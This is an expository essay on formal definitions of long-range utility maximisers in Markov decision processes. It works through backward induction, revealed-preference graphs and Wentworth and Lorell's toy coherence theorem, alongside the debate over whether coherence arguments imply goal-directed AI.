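# Long-range utility maximisers in Markov decision processes: formal definitions

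## What is a Markov decision process, and what is the question about distant goals?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results may depend partly on chance. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Economists, ecologists and researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, now use it. Most of them start with a payoff and look for the behaviour that maximises it. A smaller group, who work on the theory of agents, start with the behaviour and ask whether it is the best possible behaviour for some goal, in particular a state of affairs in the distant future. They call behaviour that passes this test a long-range utility maximiser.

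### The process and the policy

An MDP has a set of states, each describing the whole situation at one moment, and a set of actions available in each state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ at the next step. It depends only on the current state and action. This property gives the process its name, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. How the process reached s doesn't affect what can follow, unless s itself contains a record of the route. When every transition probability is 0 or 1, the process is deterministic, and the state and action together fix the next state.

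John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, describes a small deterministic example in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). The state is a whole number from 0 to 99. On each turn the player picks one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd.

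An operation that would move the number outside the range does nothing. The game lasts ten turns, and the score depends only on the final number.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. "Always add 2" is a policy for the number game. A stationary policy gives the same action every time the process is in a given state. A time-dependent policy can also depend on the turn, so at 23 it might add 2 on the fourth turn and triple on the last. Policies can also be randomised, giving each action a probability. Once the policy is fixed, the process is a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before.

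A policy specifies what to do in every state, including states that the process will never visit if it follows the policy from the usual starting state. It therefore holds more information than a record of what somebody did, because it also includes what they would have done in states they didn't reach.

### What a policy can be best for

Nothing so far gives the process a purpose. The usual way to supply one is a near reward, a payoff attached to the current step, that is, to the present state, the action or the next state. The standard aim is then to maximise the expected value of

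r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value. With γ = 0.5 it counts for about a tenth of one per cent. Another common aim is to add up the rewards of a fixed number of steps, all at full weight, and to ignore whatever comes later.

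A final-state utility works differently. It assigns a number u(s) to each state at the last time step T, and there is no reward at any earlier step. The number game has this form: a player may pass through 99 on the third turn and gain nothing by it. Control theorists often combine the two kinds of payoff and maximise

u(s_T) + Σ r(t, s_t, a_t)

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at time t. The discount factor needs no separate place in this sum, since a reward that may vary with time can absorb it. The question about distant goals begins when the second term is zero throughout.

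If u assigns every final state the same number, it makes no difference where the process ends, so every policy is equally good. A utility is called trivial if, as here, no choice in the process matters. We set trivial utilities aside because knowing that a policy is optimal for one tells us nothing about the policy.

The value function V(s, t) is the best expected utility obtainable from state s at time t. A policy is optimal from every state if following it from any state s at any time t yields an expected utility of V(s, t). This is a stronger condition than being optimal from one starting state. For example, a player who starts at 23 might play perfectly from there, but follow a policy that would lose points needlessly from a number they never reach. That policy is optimal from 23 but not from every state.

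### Working backwards from the end

Backward induction computes the value function by starting at the end and working backward. This avoids checking every possible plan, which would be hard because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of turns. An example is the number game with T = 10, where the utility of each final number is the number itself.

At t = 10 no operations remain, so V(n, 10) = n. At t = 9 one operation remains. From 97 the four operations give 97, 99, 96 and 97 (tripling would leave the range), so V(97, 9) = 99. The same check gives V(n, 9) for each of the hundred numbers.

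One turn earlier, at t = 8, a player holding 23 can use the four operations to reach 23, 25, 22 or 70.

| Number at t = 9 | What the last turn can make of it | Value at t = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 23, 25, 22, 70 | 70 |
| 25 | 50, 27, 24, 76 | 76 |
| 22 | 22, 24, 21, 11 | 24 |
| 70 | 70, 72, 69, 35 | 72 |

The best entry in the last column is 76, so V(23, 8) = 76, and the right move is to 25. A player who looked only at the size of the next number would go to 70 and finish with 72 at most. The player earns nothing for reaching 25 but can get from there to 76 in one step. With three turns left, the same calculation gives 23 a value of 82, reached through 25 and 27.

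The general rule has two lines:

V(s, T) = u(s)

V(s, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, t+1), for t < T

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The second line is the zero-reward Bellman equation. It is a special case of the equation named after Richard Bellman, who published the method in the 1950s; the usual version adds the near reward inside the maximum and multiplies the later value by γ.

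To see why the rule is right, suppose the values at time t+1 are correct. Any plan that starts from s at time t begins with some action a, which leads to some s′, and from there no plan can do better than V(s′, t+1) on average. So no plan from s can beat the maximum on the right-hand side. A plan that takes the maximising action and then continues optimally achieves this maximum. Since the values at T are correct by definition, those at T−1 are correct, then those at T−2, and so on back to the start.

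By the same argument, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when, at each state and time before T, it picks an action with the highest expected value at the next step. A single worse choice, at state s and time t, makes the expected utility from there less than V(s, t).

The utility u appears only in the first line. The second line contains the transition probabilities and holds for every final-state utility. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes the conditions as a property of the environment rather than of the agent's goals. This makes it possible to examine a policy without specifying a utility.

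### Two states and four policies

The number game has a hundred states, too many to follow by hand for long. For most purposes, a process with two states, A and B, is enough. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other state, and the outcome of each action is certain. There are four stationary policies.

| Policy | In A | In B | Where it ends, starting from A | Where it ends, starting from B |
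|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | stay | stay | A | B |
| Always move | move | move | A after an even number of steps, B after an odd number | B after an even number of steps, A after an odd number |
| Head for A | stay | move | A | A |
| Head for B | move | stay | B | B |

A time-dependent policy can use a different row of the table at each step. Over T steps there are 4^T such policies, or 64 when T is 3.

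Suppose that u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0. These are the values of the two states at the last time step. One step earlier, both states are worth 1 because the agent can reach A from either, and the same holds at every earlier time. The policy "head for A" is therefore optimal from every state. A time-dependent policy that moves arbitrarily until the last step and then goes to A (or stays there) is also optimal, since this utility does not penalise delay.

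It is easy to name a goal for *Head for A* or *Head for B*. *Always stay* is harder to explain, because it ends in A from one starting state and in B from the other, although either ending can be reached from both. It may be optimal for a goal that values the two endings equally, or for one that depends on something other than the final state. *Always move* raises the same doubt, and its final state also depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd. The theorem on final states resolves this question for each policy.

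### The question

If we are given only a policy and the transition rules, with no reward, in what sense can we say that the policy steers towards a distant goal?

Two examples from Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) illustrate the contrast: a rock and a person planning a party. A rock placed in an untidy room leaves the room much as it was. An observer could still claim that the rock is maximising a payoff for doing whatever it does, and no observation would count against this, because a payoff defined on an agent's own actions can fit any policy.

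The party planner phones friends on Monday and orders food on Wednesday. Neither action has to be worth anything to her on the day she does it. If the baker is shut, she goes to another, and if the forecast turns bad, she moves the tables indoors. These different routes lead to the same sort of Saturday evening. Someone who had never heard of the party but knew her whole policy, meaning what she would do in each situation, could learn a lot about the party by looking at where the routes meet.

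For an MDP whose last time step is T, the question is whether some non-trivial utility on the states at time T makes the policy optimal from every state. If so, the policy is a long-range maximiser. Distance here means distance in time, but it can also mean a long chain of intermediate variables between the action and its target.

The definition concerns only behaviour. A policy can satisfy it without storing a representation of its goal, just as a printed table of good moves is enough to play the number game perfectly. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth first considers a system that stores values and acts on them, and asks whether those values satisfy the Bellman equation. He then drops the store and asks whether any values that satisfy the equation would fit the policy. The second version is more useful to an outside observer, who can often see a system's choices but not the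 mechanism behind them.

The question grew out of a dispute over what it means to call something a utility maximiser. Coherence arguments claim, roughly, that an agent with inconsistent choices will sometimes end up with an outcome it likes less than another it could have had, and that an agent which avoids this acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Some writers concluded from this that advanced AI would pursue goals. Rohin Shah rejected that inference in a post that GreaterWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, an index of the debate, dates to December 2018. Katja Grace (2021) argued against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Dan H and Elliott Thornley (2023) raised a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. They argued that writers who appealed to coherence theorems had been vague about which ones they meant, and would have found that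 none existed if they had looked carefully.

Much of this dispute is about what the utility function is defined over, a point Wentworth took up. His 2022 post proposed that optimisation in the interesting sense acts on things far away from the optimiser, but it did not show that some systems optimise at a distance and others do not. His 2024 posts provide a setting in which this can be proved. The first, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, appeared in April. In the second, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, published in August, Wentworth and David Lorell take a deterministic MDP, set the reward at every step before T to zero, and ask which policies could be optimal for some utility on the final states.

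## Why is it not enough that a policy maximises some utility function?

Every policy maximises some utility function, so we learn nothing about a particular policy from the fact that it does. The claim can be informative only if we specify the utility function's domain, meaning the set of things to which it assigns numbers. Every policy maximises some utility function over complete histories of the process, or over pairs of a state and an action, but some policies do not maximise any utility function over states alone.

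### Three utilities that fit any policy

Every policy π maximises some utility function over trajectories, where a trajectory is the complete record of one run: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to s_T. Let a trajectory have utility 1 if every action in it is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π from the start gets the maximum utility of 1, whichever states occur. If the agent has already departed from π, every continuation has utility 0, so following π from then on is still optimal. The same construction works for policies that depend on the whole history.

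A near reward can do the job too:

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

Over T steps π collects a total reward of T, which is the most any policy can collect. Deviating from π loses 1 and gains nothing later, because π gets the full reward at every remaining step from every state. So π is optimal from every state, and no other policy is. If the process can stop early, the reward has to change, since an agent might give up one reward to keep the process running and collect several more. Giving a reward of 0 for π's action and −1 for any other solves this, because π then scores 0 and no policy can score higher.

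This works even when the final states differ in utility. Suppose again that u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0 in the two-state process, so that *Always stay* does badly from B. Now add a near reward of 2 for every step on which the agent stays. Moving from B to A gains 1 at the end but loses the reward of 2, so *Always stay* becomes optimal. Any reward for staying has this effect if it is larger than the difference in utility between the best and worst final states. Wentworth and Lorell give essentially this argument in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* to explain why they set all the earlier rewards to zero.

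The third is a constant utility, which every policy maximises. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth considers requiring a policy to randomise whenever actions tie. Then only a policy that randomises over all its actions in every state counts as maximising a constant utility. The definition of a long-range maximiser instead excludes constant utilities. Neither remedy rules out the reward for π's own actions, because that reward isn't constant and leaves no ties.

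### Recovering a reward from any value function

Wentworth has a further argument that starts from a value function instead of a policy. With a near reward included, the Bellman equation for a fixed number of steps is

V(s, t) = max over a of [ r(t, s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, t+1) ]

Normally we know r and want V. In the comments under *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth takes V as known and solves for r. If the reward depends only on the state and the time, it comes out of the maximum, and

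r(t, s) = V(s, t) − max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, t+1)

with u(s) = V(s, T) at the end. (The comment has the two terms on the right the other way round, which gives the reward the wrong sign.) Putting this r back into the Bellman equation returns V(s, t). Any table of numbers whatever is therefore the value function of some near reward.

Here is an arbitrary table for the two-state process with T = 2.

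| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of B | −3 | 10 | 4 |
| Best value at the next step | 10 | 4 | – |
| Near reward in A | −5 | −4 | – |
| Near reward in B | −13 | 6 | – |

An agent that starts in A loses 5, moves to B, gains 6, stays there and finishes with 4. Its total is 5, which matches the table. With no near reward, the same final values would make both states worth 4 at t = 1 and t = 0, so all four of the table's values for those times would be wrong.

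If the reward may also depend on the action, the formula needs more care. Suppose we set

r(t, s, a) = V(s, t) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, t+1)

for every action. Each action's reward plus its expected later value then comes to exactly V(s, t), so all actions tie and every policy is optimal. To single out a policy π, subtract a further 1 from the reward of every action that π doesn't take. The value function is still V, and π is now the only optimal policy. Since V and π were arbitrary, even an observer who knew both an agent's values and its choices could not rule out a near reward that explains them.

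### What a reward on states alone excludes

A reward on states can reproduce any value function, but it can't make every policy optimal. An agent with values V has to go where the next value is highest, and some policies don't do this for any interesting V.

*Always move*, the policy that swaps A and B forever, is an example. Suppose that A pays 1 at each step, B pays 0, and γ = 0.9. An agent that starts in A and stays there earns 10 in total, while one that keeps swapping earns about 5.3. For general rewards, staying in A beats swapping by

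γ (r(A) − r(B)) / (1 − γ²)

which is positive whenever A pays more. In that case leaving A is a mistake, and if B pays more, leaving B is a mistake. *Always move* is optimal only when the two states pay the same, and then so is everything else. *Always stay* fails for a similar reason, since the agent ought to leave whichever state pays less. Only *Head for A* and *Head for B* survive.

Even if the reward on states can vary with time, *Always move* is optimal from both states only if the agent's choices don't affect its reward. From either state the agent can reach both A and B at the next step. *Always move* picks B from A and A from B, and both choices are optimal only if the two states have equal value at that next step. If this holds at every step, the two states must have the same reward at every time after the start. This argument requires the policy to be optimal from both states.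 If the agent is known to start in A, *Always move* is optimal for a reward given for being in B at odd times and in A at even times.

Rewards on actions avoid this difficulty, because each move can simply earn a reward of 1. A reward on states can do the same if the state also records where the agent was one step earlier. "In B, previously in A" is then a separate state and can have its own reward. Which policies a reward on states excludes therefore depends on how much information the modeller includes in the state. Adding information to the state can also weaken a requirement that rewards depend only on final states.

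### Tasks that no near reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines a related question in reinforcement learning from the designer's side. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, maximises whatever reward she writes down. The question is whether Alice can always find a Markov reward that conveys her task when the transition rules and the discount factor are fixed. A Markov reward is a near reward, which means it may depend on the present state, the action and the next state, but not on the earlier history.

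Abel and colleagues considered three kinds of task: sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, and rankings of trajectories of a given length. They proved that each kind includes some tasks that have no suitable reward.

Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state. In the process with A and B, these are *Head for A* and *Head for B*. Suppose some near reward makes both optimal from every state. In A, one policy stays and the other leaves, so staying and leaving must be equally good there. The same is true in B. *Always stay* and *Always move* only combine these choices differently, so they are optimal too. Therefore, no near reward can make the first pair optimal without also making the second pair optimal.

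A more natural task with the same problem is "always go in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies satisfy it, one for each direction. If all four are optimal from every square, then every direction is optimal in every square, so an agent that turns at random is also optimal.

Abel and colleagues mostly measure a policy by the reward it earns from one start state, which causes another kind of failure. If two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, they earn the same reward from the start state, so no Markov reward can rank one above the other, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also explains. The two-action example remains inexpressible even when the comparison covers all states.

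Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists in any particular case. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, giving later visits less weight, and does the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. A linear program, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, then searches for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same total and these neighbouring policies a smaller one. The running time is polynomial in the size of the input.

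Abel and colleagues tried this on small processes, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the policies within a set were less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the 2021 theorem rests on counterexamples and gives no necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to have no suitable reward.

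These results are compatible with the reward function that rewards π for its own actions. Near rewards can fail when they must make several policies equally good while rejecting mixtures of them, or when they must reproduce an arbitrary ranking. But an observer who has only one policy to explain can always find a near reward that makes it optimal from every state.

### Does the triviality matter?

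Shah used a construction of this kind in his 2018 post to argue that even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility, for a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. He was responding to the argument that an agent far more intelligent than people will make no mistakes that people can spot, that an agent without such mistakes looks like a maximiser of expected utility, and that maximisers of expected utility are dangerous. If the description fits every system, including harmless ones, it can't be the reason to expect danger. Shah did not conclude that advanced AI would lack goals, but he thought the case for expecting them had to rest on something else, such as what people are likely to build.

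Richard Ngo largely agreed in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He was responding to a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. Ngo tried two definitions of "coherent" for behaviour observed over time. The first assigns utility to momentary states of the world and requires the values to satisfy the Bellman equation. The second assigns utility to whole histories.

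His test case is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. This behaviour is incoherent if utility is defined over states and the traveller could have stayed in San Francisco. If utility is defined over histories, the traveller may prefer histories that include the round trip, and any other behaviour can be explained in the same way.

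Ngo therefore considered utility over states, but found problems there too. There is no theorem that an agent's utility must be over states, and some reasonable goals are not. Suppose someone wants to write a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world in the last year may not show whether anyone read it in year 400. This is a serious objection to defining long-range goals by final-state utility, because the writer's goal is clearly long-range. A modeller can answer this objection by adding a reading record to the state, but richer states make it easier to fit a utility function to any policy.

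He also observed that the traveller never returns to exactly the original state, because by the end of the trip they are older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the journey. Strictly speaking, each choice is therefore between different outcomes, and no two choices conflict. We can ignore details like the sunburn, but we have to choose which ones, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour, and that Shah's informal notion of goal-directedness is better. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in the two definitions but stood by the post's overall argument.

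Wentworth and Lorell accept that an unrestricted utility fits everything. Their reply is that coherence was never about unrestricted utilities. It concerns "utility over some specific stuff", and in their theorem the stuff is the state at time T. (They add in a footnote that Shah, by his own account, knew the construction was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point.)

They compare the situation to electric fields. With free choice of where to put the charges, they argue, one can produce any field, so an arbitrary field can't be ruled out as an electric one. In a vacuum there are no charges, and the field has to satisfy an equation that most candidates fail. The inversion formula makes the comparison fairly exact. A physicist can calculate from a field how much charge must sit at each point, much as Wentworth calculates a near reward from a value function. Setting the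 near reward to zero is like removing the charges. (The analogy is a little loose, since a static electric field must also be free of circulation, wherever the charges are.)

*What do people mean when they say that something will become more …*, a post about the phrase "utility maximizer", considers other restrictions, including simplicity, preferences that stay the same over time, and preferences that survive small disturbances. Stability over time is too weak by itself, because a chess program could perfectly follow a fixed table of preferred moves for each position and still play badly. That table is again the reward for π's own actions. In the comments, Wentworth answered that the utility should be non-myopic, meaning that it depends on some future state of the world.

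This meets the objection that some utility function can fit any behaviour, but it doesn't supply the premise that Shah found missing. A commenter on the toy theorem asked why we should expect a superintelligence to belong to the restricted class. Wentworth answered that a system which exerts a lot of optimisation pressure on distant parts of the world, for example by making and carrying out long-term plans, must behave roughly like a maximiser of some utility over those parts. That may well be right, but it applies only to systems that exert such pressure, and we still need a separate reason to think that a given system does.

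In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. But she argues that real systems would start out with ordinary preferences, over things like money, points or clicks, and that removing the inconsistencies would probably leave them with more consistent versions of the same preferences. For example, an agent that trades red balls for blue at varying rates is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve to one than to start preferring its exact history of trades. She expects this to make systems more goal-directed on the whole, but she leaves open how strong the pressure is and allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

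## Which policies maximise a utility over final states?

When transitions are deterministic, a policy is a long-range maximiser exactly when it makes at least one choice between two final states that its other choices, alone or in combination, do not contradict. This test comes from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which also assumes a fixed last step T and no reward before it. The theorem as stated needs two small repairs. The repaired test is easy to run, but it excludes fewer policies than one might expect.

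### From choices to arrows

Take a policy π and write F(s, t) for the final state in which an agent following π ends up if it starts from state s at time t. Chance plays no part, so this is a single state. Write R(s, t) for the set of final states that the agent could reach from there by any sequence of actions. Then π is optimal from every state for a utility u exactly when

u(F(s, t)) ≥ u(y) for every y in R(s, t), at every s and t.

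This follows from the definition of the value function, because V(s, t) is the highest utility in R(s, t). The intermediate states no longer appear, leaving only comparisons between pairs of final states.

The revealed-preference graph represents these comparisons as arrows between final states. It has an arrow from x to y when there is some state and time from which the agent can reach both and the policy ends in x. In the number game, an agent that always adds 2 and holds 23 with one turn left will finish on 25. It could have finished on 22, 23 or 70, so there are arrows from 25 to each of those. The policy π is optimal for u exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every arrow x → y.

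An arrow is weaker evidence than the word "preference" suggests. Someone who ends in x when y was available may think x is better or may be indifferent, so the arrow rules out only that they think y is better. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some decision theorists now work with notions of preference that don't come from choices, but reply that a system with such preferences still makes choices, and that a coherence theorem applies to those choices.

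Single deviations from π are enough to draw the graph, so there is no need to list everything the agent could reach from every state. If the agent, at s and time t, makes one move that π wouldn't make, arrives in s′, and then goes back to following π, it ends in F(s′, t+1). Each such deviation gives an arrow from F(s, t) to F(s′, t+1). The result has fewer arrows than the full graph, but a chain of arrows replaces each missing one. Along any path from s to a final state y, each step either leaves the final state that π would reach from the current position unchanged or changes it to one that an arrow leads to, and at time T that final state is y. The number game therefore needs at most 4,000 comparisons (100 numbers, 10 turns, 4 operations), whereas there are over a million plans from each starting number.

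### The theorem and its proof

Two final states belong to the same strongly connected component if a route along the arrows leads from each to the other, directly or through other final states. The graph is strongly connected if all the final states form one component. In these terms the theorem is:

A policy is optimal from every state only for uniform utilities exactly when its revealed-preference graph is strongly connected.

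Suppose first that the graph is strongly connected and π is optimal for u. Take any two final states x and y. Utility never rises along the route from x to y, so u(x) ≥ u(y). It never rises along the route back either, so u(y) ≥ u(x). Therefore u(x) = u(y), and since x and y were arbitrary, u is uniform.

Suppose the graph is not strongly connected. Then there are final states x and y with no route from y to x. Let D be the set of y and all final states reachable from y. Let the utility be 0 on D and 1 on every other final state. This utility isn't uniform, because x gets 1 and y gets 0. Every arrow that starts in D also ends in D, so utility never rises along an arrow, and π is therefore optimal for this utility from every state.

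Wentworth and Lorell construct a more detailed utility for this second half. They list the groups of tied states so that every arrow between groups points down the list (a topological sort), and use each group's position in the list as its utility. Each group gets a different utility, so there are as few ties as the policy allows.

Their version of the first half goes through the process one step at a time. Suppose an agent can move to A or B from two different states at time t−1, and its optimal policy inconsistently goes to A from one and to B from the other. By the zero-reward Bellman equation, V(A, t) = V(B, t). The final states the policy reaches from A and B, which may be many steps later, must therefore have equal utility.

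### Cycles, and outcomes that never compete

The post excludes policies with "inconsistent revealed preferences transitively between all final states". An inconsistent preference here is a reversal, where the agent sometimes ends in x when y was available and sometimes in y when x was available. "Transitively" means that if x ties with y and y ties with z, then x ties with z. This description does not cover cycles that contain no reversal.

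Wentworth's earlier post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, has an example with a cookie, a pizza and a carrot. Each of three counters offers two of these, and an agent starts at one counter and makes a single choice.

| Counter | On offer | The agent takes | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | cookie, pizza | cookie | u(cookie) ≥ u(pizza) |
| Second | pizza, carrot | pizza | u(pizza) ≥ u(carrot) |
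| Third | carrot, cookie | carrot | u(carrot) ≥ u(cookie) |

Each pair appears only once, so the agent never reverses a choice, but the three inequalities together make all three utilities equal. If only reversals caused ties, the policy would be optimal for some utility that distinguishes between the snacks, and it isn't. The gap is near the end of the posted proof, where Wentworth and Lorell argue that preferences between groups of tied states can't form a cycle, because a cycle would be another inconsistent preference. This is right only if the definition of inconsistency includes cycles. Strong connection covers cycles of any length. Wentworth had already drawn the correct conclusion about the snacks in the earlier post.

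The word "uniform" causes a different problem. Suppose a process consists of two islands with no passage between them. Each island has two states, and the agent can stay or move to the other state on the same island. It always moves. This policy can be optimal only if the two states on each island have equal utility. No arrow joins one island to the other, so the graph is not strongly connected, and the policy is optimal for a non-uniform utility that assigns 1 to both states on the northern island and 0 to both on the southern one. But the agent can't change islands, so every policy is optimal for that utility, which makes it trivial even though it isn't uniform. The same thing happens with the snacks if the final states include the counters. No move leads to a counter, so we could give one of them a utility of 5 without affecting any choice.

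Under the corrected condition, a policy is a long-range maximiser exactly when some arrow joins two different strongly connected components, that is, when some arrow goes from x to y with no route back.

To prove this, suppose first that π is optimal for a non-trivial utility. Then there is a state and time from which the agent can reach two final states of different utility. π ends in one of the best final states available from there, so an arrow runs from that final state to a worse one. States in the same component have equal utility, so this arrow joins two components. Conversely, suppose an arrow runs from x to y and no route leads back. Then π is optimal for the utility that gives 0 to y and everything reachable from y along arrows, and 1 to all other final states. This utility is non-trivial because at some point the agent could reach either x or y.

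Economists have a similar test for shoppers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses Afriat's theorem, by which choices from budget sets are consistent with utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. A budget set contains every bundle of goods that a shopper can afford at given prices. The axiom permits a cycle of choices in which each bundle is at least as good as the next, but not one in which some rejected bundle cost strictly less than the bundle the shopper bought. Anyone who prefers more goods to fewer could have bought the cheaper bundle and added something to it, so the cheaper bundle must be strictly worse. Prices thus provide evidence of strict preference, and an MDP without near rewards has nothing comparable. A cycle in such an MDP only adds ties and never refutes maximisation outright, so the definition has to exclude trivial utilities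 separately.

### Which of the four policies pass?

In the two-state process, the agent can reach both A and B from either state whenever it has a step left, so we can decide all four cases by looking only at the time one step before the end.

| Policy | Ends, from A | Ends, from B | Arrows | Long-range maximiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | A | B | A → B and B → A | no |
| Always move | B | A | B → A and A → B | no |
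| Head for A | A | A | A → B | yes, if u(A) > u(B) |
| Head for B | B | B | B → A | yes, if u(B) > u(A) |

For *Always move*, the graph is the same whether the number of steps is even or odd. The policy ends in A from one state and in B from the other, so A and B must have equal utility. Wentworth and Lorell use *Always stay* as their opening example, on a process of any size in which every state can be reached from every other. An agent that always stays where it is treats all states as equally good.

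A policy can count as a long-range maximiser by meeting a very easy goal. In the number game, "always add 2" does so with the goal of not finishing on 0 or 1. The policy is a poor way to get a high score. From 23 with two turns left, it finishes on 27, when 76 was possible. But as long as it has a turn left, the agent never finishes on 0 or 1, because adding 2 takes it to at least 2 and an agent on 98 or 99 stays there. The policy is therefore optimal for a utility of 0 on those two numbers and 1 on the other ninety-eight. This utility is non-trivial, since an agent that holds 1 on the last turn could subtract 1 and finish on 0.

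### How many policies does the test exclude?

"Always add 2" is one of many policies that maximise a utility over final states. If a policy never ends in a certain final state that the agent could have reached, it is optimal for the goal of avoiding that state.

If a process has n states and the agent can move from any state to any state, including its current one, in a single step, then there are nⁿ stationary policies, because each policy assigns one next state to each state. With one step left, the agent reaches each state that the policy assigns at least once from some state where it could have moved to any other state instead. Each assigned state therefore has an arrow to every other final state. The remaining states have no outgoing arrows, because the agent never ends in them when it has a step left.

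If the policy's choices include all n states, every final state has an arrow to every other, and the policy fails. This happens only when the policy sends each state to a different state, which makes it one of the n! permutations of the states (n × (n−1) × … × 1). If its choices leave out even one state, an arrow leads to that state and none leads away from it, so the policy passes.

Now suppose that no two final states have the same utility. Then there is a single best state, and with one step left the agent has to go there from every state. Only n policies do this, one for each possible best state.

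| States | Stationary policies | Fail when ties are allowed | Share that fail | Pass when all utilities differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 22% | 3 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 | 3.8% | 5 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 | 0.036% | 10 |

With ten states, nearly every policy satisfies the definition if it allows ties, but only one in a billion does if it doesn't. All the states that a policy selects must tie for best, so we can examine the cases in between by limiting how many states may tie and counting the policies again.

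| Largest tie for best place | Policies that pass | Share of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0000001% |
| 2 | 46,000 | 0.0005% |
| 3 | 6,763,600 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 1,464,608,800 | 15% |
| 7 | 8,472,275,200 | 85% |
| 9 | 9,996,371,200 | 99.96% |

A policy filled in at random selects about six and a half of the ten states on average. It will very probably satisfy the definition, but for a utility under which most of the possible final states are tied for best. The strength of the definition therefore depends on how many ties it allows. In a process like this one, we learn almost nothing from knowing that a policy maximises some non-trivial utility over final states, but if that utility has a single best outcome, we know nearly everything about where the policy goes.

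A process in which the agent can reach any state in one step is also an odd choice for studying long-range behaviour. If the policy may depend on time, only its last move matters, because the agent can still get anywhere on that move. Of the 64 time-dependent policies for two states and three steps, 32 pass, and whether a policy passes doesn't depend on its first two moves.

Earlier moves begin to matter when travel takes time. Suppose an agent lives in a corridor of three rooms and can stay or go next door at each step. Three of its twelve stationary policies fail: staying put everywhere, and the two that go back and forth between two neighbouring rooms and stay in the third. Consider the policy that stays in rooms 1 and 3 and goes from room 2 to room 1. With one step, it fits a strict ranking, with room 1 best, then room 3, then room 2. With two steps, an agent in room 3 could reach room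 1 but doesn't go, so rooms 1 and 3 must tie. The policy still passes, because it fits a ranking that puts room 2 below the other two. The longer horizon gives the agent more alternatives to reject, which adds arrows to the graph and reduces the number of policies that fit a strict ranking from five to three.

### Does the theorem assume what it ought to prove?

The theorem divides policies into two classes but does not show which class a capable agent will belong to. keith_wynroe, in *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*, accepted the result but objected that it assumes most of what it should prove. Coherence theorems usually start with a set of preferences, and the hard part is proving that preferences of a certain kind yield a utility over outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell start with utilities over outcomes. They had considered it a merit that their proof needs no adversary or money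 pump (a series of trades that leaves someone with circular preferences poorer). keith_wynroe thought the proof could avoid these only because it skips the step that normally uses them.

This seems to me half right.

The theorem constructs a utility from a policy, so the agent need not have one to begin with. But it assumes that final states are the right things to rank, and that a ranking must either place one of any two final states above the other or rank them equally.

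Some agents don't rank things that way. Suppose a woman has no preference between two very different jobs, A and B, and would still have none if A paid slightly more. Call the better-paid version A+. She prefers A+ to A, and where she has no preference she keeps what she has. She therefore moves from A to A+ when offered it, but stays in A when offered B and stays in B when offered A+. The arrows run from A+ to A, from A to B and from B to A+, the same cycle as with the snacks. No non-trivial utility over the three jobs fits her choices, yet she never ends up with a job she likes less than the one she turned down.

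None of the theorems that Dan H and Thornley reviewed shows that an agent like her is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse for the agent than another available strategy. The woman could go wrong over several steps by giving up A+ for B and then B for A. *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, a discussion thread from June 2024, quotes Thornley's rule for preventing this, which is never to choose an option that you like strictly less than one you turned down earlier. An agent in an MDP can follow this rule only if the state records what it has turned down.

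A later review defends the toy theorem by assuming only that an agent will try not to act against its own goals. The review adds that what counts as acting against them depends on what the goals are about. If an agent cares about final states and can compare all of them, following a failing policy works against its goals, because whatever non-trivial utility the agent has, some other policy does at least as well from every state and better from at least one. The woman with the two jobs has no such utility, so the argument gives her no reason to change.

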